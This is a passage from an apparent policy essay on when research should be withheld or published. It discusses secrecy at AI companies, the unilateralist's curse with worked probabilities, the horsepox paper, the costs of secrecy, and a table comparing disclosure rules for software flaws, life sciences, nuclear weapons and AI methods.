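At the leading companies, commercial reasons for secrecy are hard to separate from safety reasons, because readers see only that a paper has not been published. Wasil and colleagues note that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some important papers for six months, mainly to protect its lead. The Partnership on AI warns that a company could use responsible publication as an excuse to protect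 its trade secrets.

Companies have much clearer rules for disclosing flaws in other people's software than for releasing their own methods. Anthropic publishes its deadlines for disclosing such flaws, but it has no comparable public timetable for releasing its training methods. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a difficult case between the two, because they affect other people's systems but no single maker can repair them.

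### The unilateralist's curse

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, the danger that one group will publish what the others withhold. Suppose five groups have a result that nobody should publish. Each group studies the question honestly and independently but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%.

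If each group that could publish a design has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 65% with ten groups and 88% with twenty. This can happen even if no group is reckless, because everyone makes mistakes in estimating risk, and the group that most underestimates it is the one that publishes.

The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance may not be much above 10%. Groups can reduce the risk by talking to one another, because one may learn that four others have looked at the same result and decided to withhold it. A group that finds it is alone in wanting to publish has good reason to doubt its judgement.

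When one journal rejects a paper, its authors can submit it to another. In 2018 a journal published a paper on how scientists had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, although critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. At least two other journals had rejected it, though not necessarily because of the danger.

A rule that lets any one person block publication creates the opposite problem. If five people must all agree to publish a harmless result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that it stays secret is also 41%. Conjecture has this problem because it requires everyone on a project to agree. A majority vote would guard against both kinds of mistake, but only if every group that has the result accepts the outcome, and a group that nobody knows about cannot take part.

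### What secrecy costs

People notice when publishing a design helps an attacker, but few notice when withholding one leaves a mistake uncorrected or a defence unbuilt. For example, outsiders found errors in the checking program that Google published, but they could not examine the quantum circuits that Google withheld.

Secrecy also slows defenders who are not given access. Hospitals, small companies and scientists in poorer countries may need a warning as much as a large institution does, but they are less likely to have contacts who can get them access. Vetting can make this worse if it favors people with famous employers or existing collaborations.

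Secrecy gives those with access power over everyone else. The editors of *The Progressive* made this complaint about nuclear secrecy. Wasil and colleagues argue that limiting how many companies can build advanced AI could reduce dangerous competition, but they accept that this benefit depends on the leading companies being fairly responsible. If those companies are irresponsible, secrecy protects them from rivals and from critics who could have exposed their behavior.

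A fixed date for reviewing each secret would limit these drawbacks, because officials and companies would then have to justify keeping it instead of keeping it by default. The Partnership on AI lists such reviews among its options. The American policy on dangerous biology will require its national review body to publish a yearly account of its recommendations, which should at least let outsiders see how often it objects.

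### Where the rules conflict

All these institutions have to judge who could already have the information, whether publishing it would help defenders, and whether anyone can fix the weakness. They differ most in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Field | Who decides on publication | What happens by default | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | The finder | The finder publishes at the deadline | On a date set in advance |
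| Life sciences in the US | Authors and journals, after funders have approved the work | The journal publishes | No general rule |
| Nuclear weapons in the US | Government officials | The information stays secret | When officials declassify it |
| Methods at leading AI companies | The company | The company keeps them | When the company chooses |

Security researchers expect a secret to last only weeks or months, so they use that time to release a fix. Nuclear officials expect a delay of years to be valuable even if other countries eventually succeed. Both can be right, because an AI agent can test thousands of guesses about a program in a day, while a weapons programme needs factories and scarce materials. But these approaches would not transfer well between fields. Publishing a pathogen design after 30 days would expose people long before anyone could make a vaccine, and permanently banning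 discussion of browser flaws would leave users unprotected against the next person to find one.

Some discoveries fall under more than one set of rules. Microsoft's study concerned both a program that its makers could repair within months and biological designs that might stay dangerous for much longer. The team applied a security rule to the program and restricted access to the designs. An AI company whose model finds a new biological hazard has less guidance. Under security practice, it would warn whoever can fix the problem, but there may be no such person, and the American ban on funding dangerous biology does not cover privately funded work done only on a computer. The company would have to decide alone, as would any other company that found the same hazard.
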